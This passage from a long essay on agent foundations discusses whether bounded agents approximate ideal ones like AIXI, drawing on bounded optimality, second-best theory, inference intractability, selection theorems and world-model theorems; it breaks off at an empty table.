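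If all frames were equally good, there would be no fact about whether an amoeba is an agent, and the bottom-up strategy could not discover what agents have in common by studying examples. The more modest conclusion is that a theorist must state her frame and check whether her results survive reasonable changes to it. Some existing results easily do. For example, the argument that a cell needs integral feedback to adapt precisely requires no assumptions about agency or goals, so it holds whether or not *E. coli* is an agent. But the figure for how well the cell uses its information depends on treating moving towards food as its goal.

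The top-down strategy has the same problem at a later stage. AIXI is defined with a boundary and a reward, but anyone who wants to know whether a trained neural network resembles it must first decide what counts as the network's actions and reward.

### Borrowed goals

Some of these criteria, meant for finding agents in nature, take their definition of a goal from the theory of ideal agents.

| Criterion | What someone has to supply | What counts as a goal |
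|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Inputs and outputs, lists of devices and goals | A utility function that the system usually maximises |
| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, mechanisms and possible experiments | A utility whose expected value the system maximises |
| Free energy principle | Equations of motion and a suitable division of the states | The states the system usually occupies |
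| Biehl and Virgo | Inputs, outputs and a decision problem | Expected reward, with later rewards counting for less |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | A boundary and a period of time | Continued existence |

Three of the five use some form of expected utility or reward. The free energy principle doesn't, but its account of belief comes from Bayes' theorem, which is also part of the ideal. Borrowing from the ideal is reasonable if the purpose is to predict a system or analyse its safety, but it limits what a bottom-up theorist can conclude. If she searches for agents using Biehl and Virgo's criterion, every agent she finds will have Bayesian beliefs and act optimally on them, because the criterion excludes any that don't. Her search therefore can't show whether natural agents resemble ideal ones.

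Kolchinsky and Wolpert's criterion identifies agents by whether they depend on information about their environment to persist. A system can meet this criterion without having a utility function or obeying Bayes' theorem, so someone who found agents this way could then examine what they contain. But the criterion avoids those requirements by assuming that only its own persistence matters to a system, which excludes many of the goals that people have and might give to an AI.

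## Whether a limited agent is an approximation of an ideal one

A machine that counts tiger growls but can't count past 2 fails Biehl and Virgo's exact test for Bayesian beliefs, though most people would still call it roughly Bayesian. The top-down strategy relies on this kind of approximation. A theorist who limits AIXI to finite computation hopes to get an agent that is similar to AIXI but somewhat worse.

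This hope rests on two assumptions. The first is that an agent does better as it gets closer to the ideal. The second is that the correct theory of an agent converges to the theory of the ideal one as the agent's time and memory grow. Hutter assumed something like this when he expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's. The second assumption doesn't imply the first, because an agent could reach the ideal with unlimited resources and still get worse at several points along the way.

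### Repairing one fault at a time

Economists ran into the problem with the first assumption in the 1950s. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that if a market violates two or more of the conditions for ideal efficiency, removing one violation may not make it work better, though it had seemed obvious that it would. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* points out that adding another violation could even be an improvement.

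Suppose a factory is the only seller of a chemical. It can sell $q$ units at a price of $14 - q$. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to a river, and the factory doesn't pay for that damage. So the market has two faults, a lack of competition and free pollution. The table gives the total benefit to everyone, after all costs, with and without each fault.

| | Pollution is free | Sellers pay for the damage |
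|---|---|---|
| One seller | 30 (6 units sold) | 24 (4 units sold) |
| Many competing sellers | 24 (12 units sold) | 32 (8 units sold) |

A single seller keeps output low to hold the price up, while free pollution encourages too much output, so the two faults largely cancel out. Correcting both raises the benefit from 30 to 32, but correcting either one alone lowers it to 24.

The same thing happened with MC-AIXI-CTW. AIXI never acts at random, but Veness and colleagues had to add random exploratory moves because their agent planned only a few cycles ahead. The short planning horizon already departed from the ideal, and the random moves improved the agent by departing from it again.

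More search can do harm too. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found games in which a program chooses worse moves when it looks further ahead. A program that can't search to the end of a game has to estimate who is winning where it stops, and some estimates are wrong. Suppose a player has two possible moves, both of which lose, and each estimate is wrong 10% of the time. A program that evaluates the current position directly will mistake it for a win 10% of the time. One that looks a move ahead will make this mistake if either of its two estimates is wrong, which happens $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the time. If both moves win, looking ahead reduces the error from 10% to 1%. Which effect is larger depends on the game, and in chess deeper search clearly helps.

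The theory of second best shows only that a partial repair *can* do harm. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* contains the complaint that the theory suits blackboard demonstrations but can't advance the analysis of real public issues. That seems a fair warning against using it to dismiss the top-down strategy altogether. But the theory does mean that someone who weakens one of AIXI's assumptions can't take for granted that the others are still worth keeping, and has to test the resulting agent.

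### When the approximation is just as hard

Many cognitive scientists model perception and explanation as Bayesian inference, although exact Bayesian inference would take far too long on problems of realistic size. The usual answer is that the mind only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that this doesn't solve the problem, because most or all forms of approximation are as intractable as the exact calculation unless one restricts the problems the mind has to solve.

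This can happen with a logic puzzle that has 100 on-off switches and a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off", where the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Every known method for solving all such puzzles can take exponentially longer as the number of switches grows, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable.

Now turn the puzzle into a question about probability. Set every switch by tossing a fair coin, then toss one more coin. A lamp lights if this last coin lands heads and the switches obey all the rules, or if it lands tails and every switch is off. Someone sees that the lamp is lit and wants to know how likely it is that the last coin landed heads. If $s$ settings obey the rules, Bayes' theorem gives

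$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{lit}) = \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

This is 0 if the puzzle has no solution and at least ½ if it has one. An estimate accurate to within 0.2 would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution, so getting even a rough estimate is as hard as determining whether a solution exists.

Simulating coin tosses doesn't help, because the lamp hardly ever lights. If the puzzle has one solution, the lamp lights about once in $2^{100}$ attempts, which would take around 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is hard in this sense for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* cites their proof, but also notes that some distributions are easy to sample from and hard to calculate exactly.

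Changing what counts as an approximation doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout considers the search for the most probable explanation of some evidence, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. An approximation could be an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, differs from it in only a few details, or ranks among the top few. It could also be a method that usually finds the best explanation but sometimes fails. Kwisthout argues that all four kinds of approximation are intractable in general.

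These results concern the hardest cases, and real problems may be much easier. Exact inference is fast if each variable has few possible values and the network has low *tree-width*, which means roughly that its graph is close to a tree. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, looks for similar conditions under which approximation is fast.

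The claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference could therefore still be true, but only together with a claim about the kinds of problem that minds face. Much of the explanation then comes from this second claim, which the Bayesian ideal doesn't supply. Similarly, MC-AIXI-CTW is fast because it considers a restricted set of hypotheses, not because it has an efficient way to approximate AIXI's average over all programs.

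### Taking the limit too early

The assumption that the ideal is a limit has a different problem. A forum critic of AIXI-based research borrowed a warning from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that many paradoxes in probability theory arise from taking an infinite limit too early in a calculation.

A series of plans can approach a limiting plan without their results approaching its result, as the philosopher John Pollock's example of a wine that keeps improving shows. Suppose a bottle opened in year $n$ gives $1 - 1/n$ units of pleasure. Someone who will live for 100 years should open it in the last year and get 0.99. As the lifespan grows, the pleasure approaches 1. But an immortal who always waits another year, because the wine will be better then, never opens the bottle and gets 0. The mortals' plans approach the immortal's plan, since they agree with it for longer and longer, but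 their pleasure approaches 1 instead of the immortal's 0.

The critic thought AIXI took the limit too early by assuming unlimited computation from the start, and that AIXItl was optimal only if one ignored an astronomically large fixed amount of computation. A better theory would start with finite computation, as probability theory starts with finite information, and take the limit only at the end. It might describe how an agent becomes more certain of a calculation's result as it gets more time to work on it.

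The researcher on the other side of that discussion, a defender of unbounded analysis, wanted to use only idealised algorithms that finite programs could approximate as closely as one liked, and didn't expect contradictions if people used them correctly. This rule is sensible but not quite enough. Finite plans approximate the plan of never opening the wine, yet that plan is terrible, because two histories can agree for any length of time and still differ greatly in value. If the immortal discounts later pleasures enough, this can't happen, and the immortal should open the bottle at some point. Continuity of this kind also guaranteed an optimal policy in the version of AIXI with general utility functions. So the critic was right that taking the limit can mislead, but in this case a theorist can say when it is safe.

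### Starting from the machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed that AI researchers aim for a property that real programs could have. No real program can be perfectly rational, which means acting at every moment to maximise expected utility, because working out the best action takes time. Researchers often settled for programs that eventually give the answer that was right when the program started computing. But a chess program can meet that standard and still take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose a move.

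Another option is to make the agent decide how much thinking each choice deserves. That decision also takes computation, though, and it is often harder than the original choice. Russell and Subramanian avoided this problem by asking which *program* is best, since that is what a designer controls. The ideal policy and the bounded-optimal program have similar formulas:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, \mathbf{E})$$

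$\mathbf{E}$ is now a set of environments, each with a probability. On the left, $f$ can be any policy, and the formula doesn't include a machine. On the right, $\ell$ has to be a program that machine $M$ can run, and any delay in running it affects its score.

Suppose a machine has 10 seconds to make a choice, and that its designer has three programs to choose from.

| Program | Time needed | Value of its choice if it finishes | Value with a 10-second limit |
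|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 100 seconds | 100 | 0 |
| The same search, cut off early | 10 seconds | 20 | 20 |
| A simple rule | Under a second | 70 | 70 |

The ideal policy makes the choice worth 100, but this machine can't make that choice in time. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for a simple type of machine with a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value among those that finish in time. In this example, that procedure is the simple rule. Although the shortened search works more like the ideal policy, it is worth 50 less than the rule.

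A faster machine might not change this. If the value of the shortened search rose steadily from 20 at 10 seconds to 100 at 100 seconds, it would overtake the rule at about 66 seconds. A machine five times as fast could do 50 seconds' worth of search in the time allowed and should still use the rule, but one seven times as fast should search. Someone who kept speeding up the search would eventually reach the ideal, but for most of the way their program would be worse than the rule.

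Uncertain deadlines can favour a feature that ideal agents don't have at all. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running only the best procedure is worth $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, because there is a 70% chance that the deadline comes before it finishes. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth

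$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The 5-second procedure alone would do equally well in this case, but a series of procedures did better in a more realistic example. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes and has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. When letters arrived at about six a minute, the best sequence of networks did 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. Russell and Subramanian concluded that a bounded agent should probably have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. An agent that can calculate instantly has no use for a crude first answer, so a theorist who studied only ideal agents would have no reason to look for one.

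Russell and Subramanian also believed that simple designs that would choose perfectly given enough time might be poor starting points for building bounded-optimal agents. They called this belief unproven, and it remains unproven as a general claim. The 10-second example illustrates how it could be true but doesn't show how often it is.

### Finding the best program

Defining the bounded-optimal program is much easier than finding it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. One or more of them will have the best expected results in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian said they couldn't yet identify which. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who also argues that bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents, says that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be impossible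 because the design problem is itself intractable. He adds that a program is optimal only for some expected set of problems, and it isn't obvious how to choose that set.

Bounded optimality avoids the flaw that ruled out perfect rationality, which is that the ideal agent has to do its calculations every time it acts. A designer can instead spend years looking for a good program that then runs in a second. The designer still may not find the best one, so some program meets the standard of bounded optimality, though perhaps nobody can find it.

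Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, once the problems are complex enough, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. They then described a way to handle an unknown deadline, which is to run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, for 4, for 8 and so on.

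In their simple examples, a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for the repeated work. Suppose the best program for the real deadline takes $T$ seconds. One of the doubling deadlines is at least $T$ but less than $2T$. The runs up to and including that one take less than twice its length in total, so less than $4T$. So a designer who doesn't know the deadline loses at most a factor of four in speed.

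Approximation is also less of a problem when the target is the bounded optimum. Suppose a learning algorithm finds procedures that are each within 0.02 of the best for their running time, and estimates their values to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that an agent built from these procedures is at most $0.02 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ worse than the bounded-optimal one. The guarantee holds because their agent runs procedures in sequence and uses the best answer so far. It might not hold for a more complicated agent whose parts depend on one another.

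### Limited minds in psychology

Psychologists use bounded optimality to explain human behaviour. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz was using the term by 1987, and a 2015 article he wrote with Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum applies related ideas to brains, minds and machines. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described a method called *resource-rational analysis*. A researcher first describes a problem that people face, then makes assumptions about which mental operations they can perform and how much time and effort these take. The researcher works out which strategy would best balance results against time and effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis.

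People often guess each outcome about as often as it occurs. If a light is green 70% of the time and red 30%, many people guess green about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always guessed green. In "One and Done?" (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues suggested that people may decide by imagining a few possible outcomes, and that imagining very few can be sensible.

Suppose each imagined outcome is green with probability 0.7 and takes a second to imagine, and the person guesses whichever colour came up more often. The table shows how well this works when each guess takes a further 10 or 60 seconds to carry out.

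| Outcomes imagined | Chance of being right | Correct guesses per hour (10 seconds each) | Correct guesses per hour (60 seconds each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 35.1 |
| 5 | 63% | 152 | 35.2 |

Imagining more outcomes always brings the person closer to the ideal of 70%. But when guesses are quick, the person gets the most guesses right by imagining only one outcome for each, which produces the proportional guessing that looks irrational. When guesses are slow, the person gets more right by imagining more outcomes.

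The analysis is only as good as its assumptions about how much an agent loses by using time or effort to make a decision. A psychologist who can choose these losses freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal, just as an observer who can choose the rewards can make a stone look like a successful agent. Good studies avoid this by predicting how behaviour will change when the experimenter changes one of the losses, for example by giving people less time.

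### When getting closer does help

The philosopher Julia Staffel defends the idea that limited reasoners should try to approximate an ideal. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that when people's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, becoming less incoherent can make their beliefs more accurate and protect them from losing bets. But not every way of becoming less incoherent has these benefits.

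Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. A bookmaker could sell this person two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The person would spend $1.20 and get back $1.

Inaccuracy can be measured by squaring the difference between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the results.

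| Belief in rain, belief in no rain | Sure loss to the bookmaker | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | None | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Lowering both beliefs together improves accuracy at every step, whether or not it rains, so a partial repair here brings a partial benefit. The beliefs in the last row are also coherent, but they are much less accurate than the original ones if it rains. Moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs guarantees a benefit, but becoming coherent in some other way may not. Which beliefs are nearest depends on how one measures distance, and this has to suit the measure of accuracy.

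Staffel's argument is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the theory of second best that limited reasoners should ignore ideals, because it describes conditions under which approximating an ideal reliably helps. But those conditions are demanding. The argument compares sets of beliefs and leaves out the effort of moving between them, and with thousands of related beliefs it can be very hard even to find the nearest coherent set. It also covers only coherence, which is one aspect of rationality. Nobody has a comparable result showing that an agent does better with every step it takes towards AIXI, and the shortened search shows that no such result could hold for every measure of closeness.

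### Whether bounded agents have a clean theory

Even if limited agents are poor copies of ideal ones, a single elegant theory might still cover both. Wyeth, who wrote *We are confused about agency*, said in the essay's 2026 discussion that he didn't expect one. He was objecting to a slogan popular in agent foundations, though he was only about 65% confident that it was wrong. He compared agency to life. Evolution and the laws of thermodynamics apply to all living things, but organisms rely on many different mechanisms, and biologists don't expect one compact theory to explain them all.

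One critic thought this missed the point of the slogan. The critic thought expected utility theory has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory is still undiscovered, as was the case in physics before Einstein. Wyeth answered that he saw no reason to expect a grand theory of bounded rationality, and that researchers might need different theories for different aspects of agency. The critic then accepted that the argument assumed a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

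Another critic tried to support that assumption by arguing that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded ones in the limit. Physicists impose a similar requirement on new theories. Relativity, for example, turns into Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth objected that this doesn't show that a clean bounded theory exists. The critic replied that the point was meant to explain why they had started with different expectations, not to prove anything.

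Wyeth is right about the logic, and the requirement is weaker than it looks because bounded optimality already comes close to meeting it. In the 10-second example, full search becomes the best program once the limit reaches 100 seconds. More generally, a bigger and faster machine can carry out more policies, so its best program can get closer to the ideal score. But we can infer very little about how a program works from its score, since Leike and Hutter proved that a fixed table of actions, which does no planning, can score almost as well as AIXI. A theory can therefore have the right limit and still be useless for understanding an agent that has only 10 seconds.

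The limit is useful in physics because relativity also gives the size of the error. A clock in a car travelling at 30 metres per second runs slow by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so engineers know they can ignore the effect. Nobody has a general formula for how far an agent with a given processor will fall short of the ideal, or how its behaviour will differ. Such a formula would be much better evidence for the critics than the limit alone.

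Researchers have formulas like this for particular tasks. The bound on how fast *E. coli* can climb a gradient relates its performance to the number of bits it receives per second. Russell and Subramanian's factor of four is an upper limit on the disadvantage of not knowing a deadline. Wyeth expects some general principles and constraints, so clean results about bounded agents like these don't contradict him. The two results also have little to do with each other, which is roughly what he predicts.

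He also said his intuitions from theoretical computer science counted against an elegant complete theory. The work on intractability gives this view some support, since a theory of what every bounded agent should do would have to cover problems for which even a rough answer is too hard to compute. Russell and Subramanian, though optimistic about their own approach, also thought the best procedure for an agent might be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

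A third critic agreed that bounded agents probably won't have an elegant complete theory, but thought this mattered less than Wyeth supposed. A laptop's operating system has to be complicated because it handles a keyboard, a screen, wireless networks and several kinds of memory. People can still understand it far better than an equally long pile of machine code, because it is organised according to principles. The critic added that biologists who had just learned to classify species might have thought they had the concepts they needed, before anyone knew about evolution or genes. Wyeth suspected that the theory of agency was already more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he wasn't sure of the history. His doubts about a single elegant theory seem reasonable, but they leave plenty of room for discoveries like evolution and genes, which might be enough for most researchers'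 practical purposes.

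## Whether selection produces agents with ideal-like parts

If evolution, markets and training all tend to produce systems with beliefs, goals and world-models, then natural systems are moving towards the ideal agent. The two strategies should then lead to much the same theory.

Wentworth introduced the term "selection theorem" for results that could settle this. He is most interested in theorems about internal components. For example, someone who knew that training tends to produce goals stored in a particular form would know what to look for inside a neural network.

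### From bad trades to extinction

Many selection theorems begin as *coherence arguments*, which show that an agent without some property will harm its own interests. The standard example is an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. Suppose it starts with A and 100 units, and a trader offers it B, then C, then A. After these three trades it has A again, but only 97 units. After 33 rounds of this, it has A and 1 unit.

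This is a good reason not to have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that agents with them are rare. That would also require that such agents meet these trades and leave fewer offspring because of what they lose. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of cyclic and consistent agents. Each agent gets 100 units per generation and has offspring in proportion to what it has left at the end. If every cyclic agent goes round the cycle once per generation, the ratio of cyclic to consistent agents after 100 generations is $0.97^{100}$, or about 1 to 21. If the trader never comes, the ratio stays at 1 to 1.

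For selection to favour consistent agents, consistency must also use fewer resources than it saves. If keeping preferences consistent required a bigger brain that used 5 units per generation, consistent agents would finish with 95 units and cyclic ones with 97, so selection would favour the cyclic ones.

Even when all these premises hold, this kind of selection only removes preference cycles, so Wentworth's firm with two owners would survive it without a utility function.

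Training can also favour behaviour that earns less. In Newcomb's problem, an agent earns more if it is disposed to take only the opaque box. In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied such problems using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. They proved that a Q-learner that keeps trying every action can settle on a policy only if no other action would earn more while the predictor still expects that policy. Taking only the opaque box fails this test, because an agent expected to do so would get an extra \$1,000 by taking both boxes. Such a learner therefore can't settle on taking only the opaque box, even though that policy would earn it the most.

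### Betting to survive

The *Kelly criterion*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, is a clear case of selection favouring something other than the highest expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each bet on heads doubles the stake or loses it. The gambler stakes the same fraction $f$ of their money each time. The average growth rate of their wealth is

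$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.2$. The table shows what happens to each unit of starting money after 100 bets. The last column assumes 60 wins and 40 losses, which is the middle outcome.

| Fraction staked | Expected wealth | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

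A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything on every bet. The expected wealth of 83 million comes entirely from the case where all 100 bets win, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{22}$. In a market of gamblers who stake different fixed fractions of their wealth, those who stake 20% will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money.

The Kelly gambler still maximises an expected value, that of the logarithm of wealth, and in that sense the result supports the ideal. But the logarithm comes from the way gains multiply, and the gambler may not value log wealth for its own sake.

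The result also depends on whether individuals share the same risks. Suppose a million plants each have a 60% chance of doubling in a year and a 40% chance of dying. If the plants live or die independently, their number grows by very nearly 20% a year, so a strategy of risking everything does well. If a single drought would kill them all, the same strategy leads to extinction in the first drought. Some desert plants do avoid risking everything, by holding back part of their seed each year. So a theorist can't work out what utility function selection will favour without knowing which individuals share the same risks.

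### What a good regulator has to contain

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem about internal models in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". The title became a slogan in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, but they proved much less than it suggests.

Suppose a regulator sees whether the weather is cold, mild or hot and then heats a room, leaves it alone or cools it. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If it sometimes heats and sometimes cools in the same weather, with different results, it could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common result. If two actions have the same result in the same weather, it can drop one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes one fixed action for each state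 of the system, and Conant and Ashby called this matching of actions to states a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, remark that it takes some imagination to get the slogan from this theorem, since the matching can be trivial. If a room is so well insulated that the weather doesn't affect it, a regulator that always does nothing is perfect, yet it contains no information about the weather. In the theorem, the regulator also sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to remember or infer anything.

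Wentworth repaired the theorem in his 2021 post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator sees some evidence $X$ about a hidden state $S$ and keeps a summary $M$. It learns its task later, and must then act using only $M$ and the task. For example, a forecaster looks at the clouds and later has to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains. If the only possible price is 50 cents, $M$ just has to record whether rain is more likely than not. But if the price could be anything, $M$ has to distinguish a cloud pattern that means a 62% chance of rain from one that means 68%, because at 65 cents the forecaster should refuse the ticket after the first pattern and buy it after the second.

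Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator's summary must contain the whole probability distribution $P(S \mid X)$. This is a step towards the ideal, because Bayes' theorem would give the same distribution. But the result depends on the tasks being varied, so the machine that can't count tiger growls past 2 may have all the memory it needs if its only task is to open a door.

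### The internal model principle

Control engineering has a version of this idea called the *internal model principle*. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that fully cancels a certain type of disturbance must contain a model of whatever produces it. For example, a controller that keeps a platform steady against a regular eight-second swell needs a part that can oscillate every eight seconds by itself. For a constant disturbance, it needs a part that can hold a constant value. The integral feedback in *E. coli* uses methyl groups to hold such a value.

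Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, give a precise definition of "model" here. For systems without inputs, $M$ models $X$ if a map $\mu$ from the states of $X$ onto the states of $M$ satisfies

$$\mu(\text{next}_X(x)) = \text{next}_M(\mu(x)).$$

Moving $X$ forward one step and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then moving $M$ forward one step. For example, a device that alternates between "odd" and "even" models the months of the year. A device that shows only the season does not, because the season in one month doesn't determine the season in the next. April and May are both in spring, but June is in summer.

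In their version of the principle, an environment disturbs a *plant*, the thing being controlled, and the controller eventually keeps the plant and environment within a set of target states. From then on, the controller's behaviour no longer depends on new information from the plant, and it stays synchronised with the environment by itself. Baltieri and colleagues add that one of the principle's usual assumptions seems hard to justify.

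Baltieri and colleagues then show that whenever a system contains a model in this sense, one can also interpret it as a Bayesian reasoner. They use the kind of interpretation that Biehl and Virgo applied to machines with beliefs, but here the beliefs are only lists of which states are possible, with no probabilities. The reasoning is also very simple, since the beliefs change with time and never in response to what the system observes. Someone who has set a watch correctly and no longer looks at the sun has beliefs of this kind about the time of day. They therefore regard the Bayesian notion of a model as the more general one. Their result doesn't show that good controllers learn from evidence as AIXI does.

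### Whether a thermostat has a model

These definitions help with the forum dispute over whether a thermostat contains a model of its surroundings. The participant who thought it did said that the engineers had done the modelling beforehand, as evolution had for the amoeba's gene network. The critic's test was whether one can get that knowledge out of the thermostat. One can ask the engineers what would happen if the heater stayed on, but nothing in the thermostat contains a prediction. For more complicated devices, such as an automatic anti-aircraft gun, the critic thought people would have to look inside to see whether they contained a model. The critic also couldn't match Conant and Ashby's terms to any control system.

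The significance of any theorem about models depends on how this dispute is settled. If every structure that suits its surroundings counts as a model, then a key contains a model of its lock, and finding a model in a bacterium is no evidence that the bacterium resembles AIXI. If only an explicit simulation counts, then many good controllers have no model, and Conant and Ashby's slogan is false.

The internal model principle makes the answer more precise. A simple thermostat lets the temperature drift up and down around its setting, so the principle doesn't apply to it. A better controller uses integral feedback to hold the temperature exactly at the setting while the house loses heat at a steady rate. Its running total of past errors settles at whatever value replaces the lost heat, which makes it a model of a constant disturbance. PID controllers, a very common type that the critic gave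 as an example of controllers without models, do contain a model in the engineers' sense, because the I stands for "integral", which is this running total. The model is tiny, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if the heater stayed on, which was the critic's question.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

Two more recent theorems turn the critic's test into a method in which an experimenter gives a very capable agent carefully chosen problems and works out from its choices what it must know.

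Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision whose value depends on several hidden variables. They assume that its regret, measured here in expected utility, stays below a bound $\delta$ even when experimenters change the environment, for instance by fixing one variable or altering it at random. The agent learns what changed but can't practise in the new environment.

Suppose a gardener has to decide whether to spray a sealed greenhouse. Spraying is worth 4 if there is mould inside and costs 1 if there isn't. Let $p$ be the probability of mould when the air is kept dry. Experimenters keep the air dry with probability $q$ and otherwise remove all the mould. They tell the gardener $q$ but not which they did. The expected value of spraying is

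$$q\,(4p - (1-p)) - (1-q) = 5pq - 1,$$

so a perfect gardener sprays when $q$ is above $1/(5p)$. If the experimenters lower $q$ and see the gardener stop at 0.4, then $p$ must be 0.5. If they repeat the test with damp air and the gardener stops at 0.25, the probability of mould in damp air must be 0.8. The experimenters have now found out from the gardener's spraying alone that damp causes mould, and by how much.

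Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of this type, enough such tests reveal every causal relation among the variables that affect the agent's utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases where, for example, a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average. If the agent is imperfect, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the recovered model may lack some weak causal links.

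They tested a simple version on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method correctly identified which variable was the cause in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated to make the best decision except where the regret bound allowed a worse one, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors but not that trained systems meet its conditions.

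Those conditions are demanding. The experimenter must know the agent's utility function and the full list of variables, and the agent must cope with changes to every variable. The agent's decision can't affect any variable that in turn affects its utility. This excludes most tasks in control and reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the restriction.

### Reading a world model from an agent's goals

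*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. An experimenter can give the agent a goal that is a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

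To find out what the agent knows about one action, the experimenter gives it an either-or goal. Suppose a lever releases a ball 70% of the time. A robot can succeed in either of two ways:

- press the blue button, then pull the lever ten times and get at most $k$ balls; or
- press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and get more than $k$ balls.

The robot's first move shows which result it treats as more likely. Getting at most six balls has a probability of 35%, and getting at most seven has a probability of 62%. A perfect robot therefore presses red for $k$ up to 6 and blue from 7 onwards. The experimenter subtracts a half from the switching point, 7, and divides by the number of pulls, which gives $6.5/10 = 0.65$. With 100 pulls, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a full model of how the environment behaves.

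Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability is $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each pull adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. With $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate for the lever is within about 0.15 of the truth. With 100 pulls, which make a goal of depth 201, it is within 0.05. Even a robot with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at goals of that depth would give an estimate within 0.15. But for a result that happens once in 1,000 tries, the error with 100 pulls and $\delta = 0.1$ could still be more than three times the probability, so a competent agent needn't know much about rare events.

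An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world-model. Richens and colleagues show this with an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so we can't infer the probabilities from an agent's choices.

The experiment used a generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results for each action in each state. The agents learned about it from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities. For comparison, the average probability of a possible result is at least 0.2.

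| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 100 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
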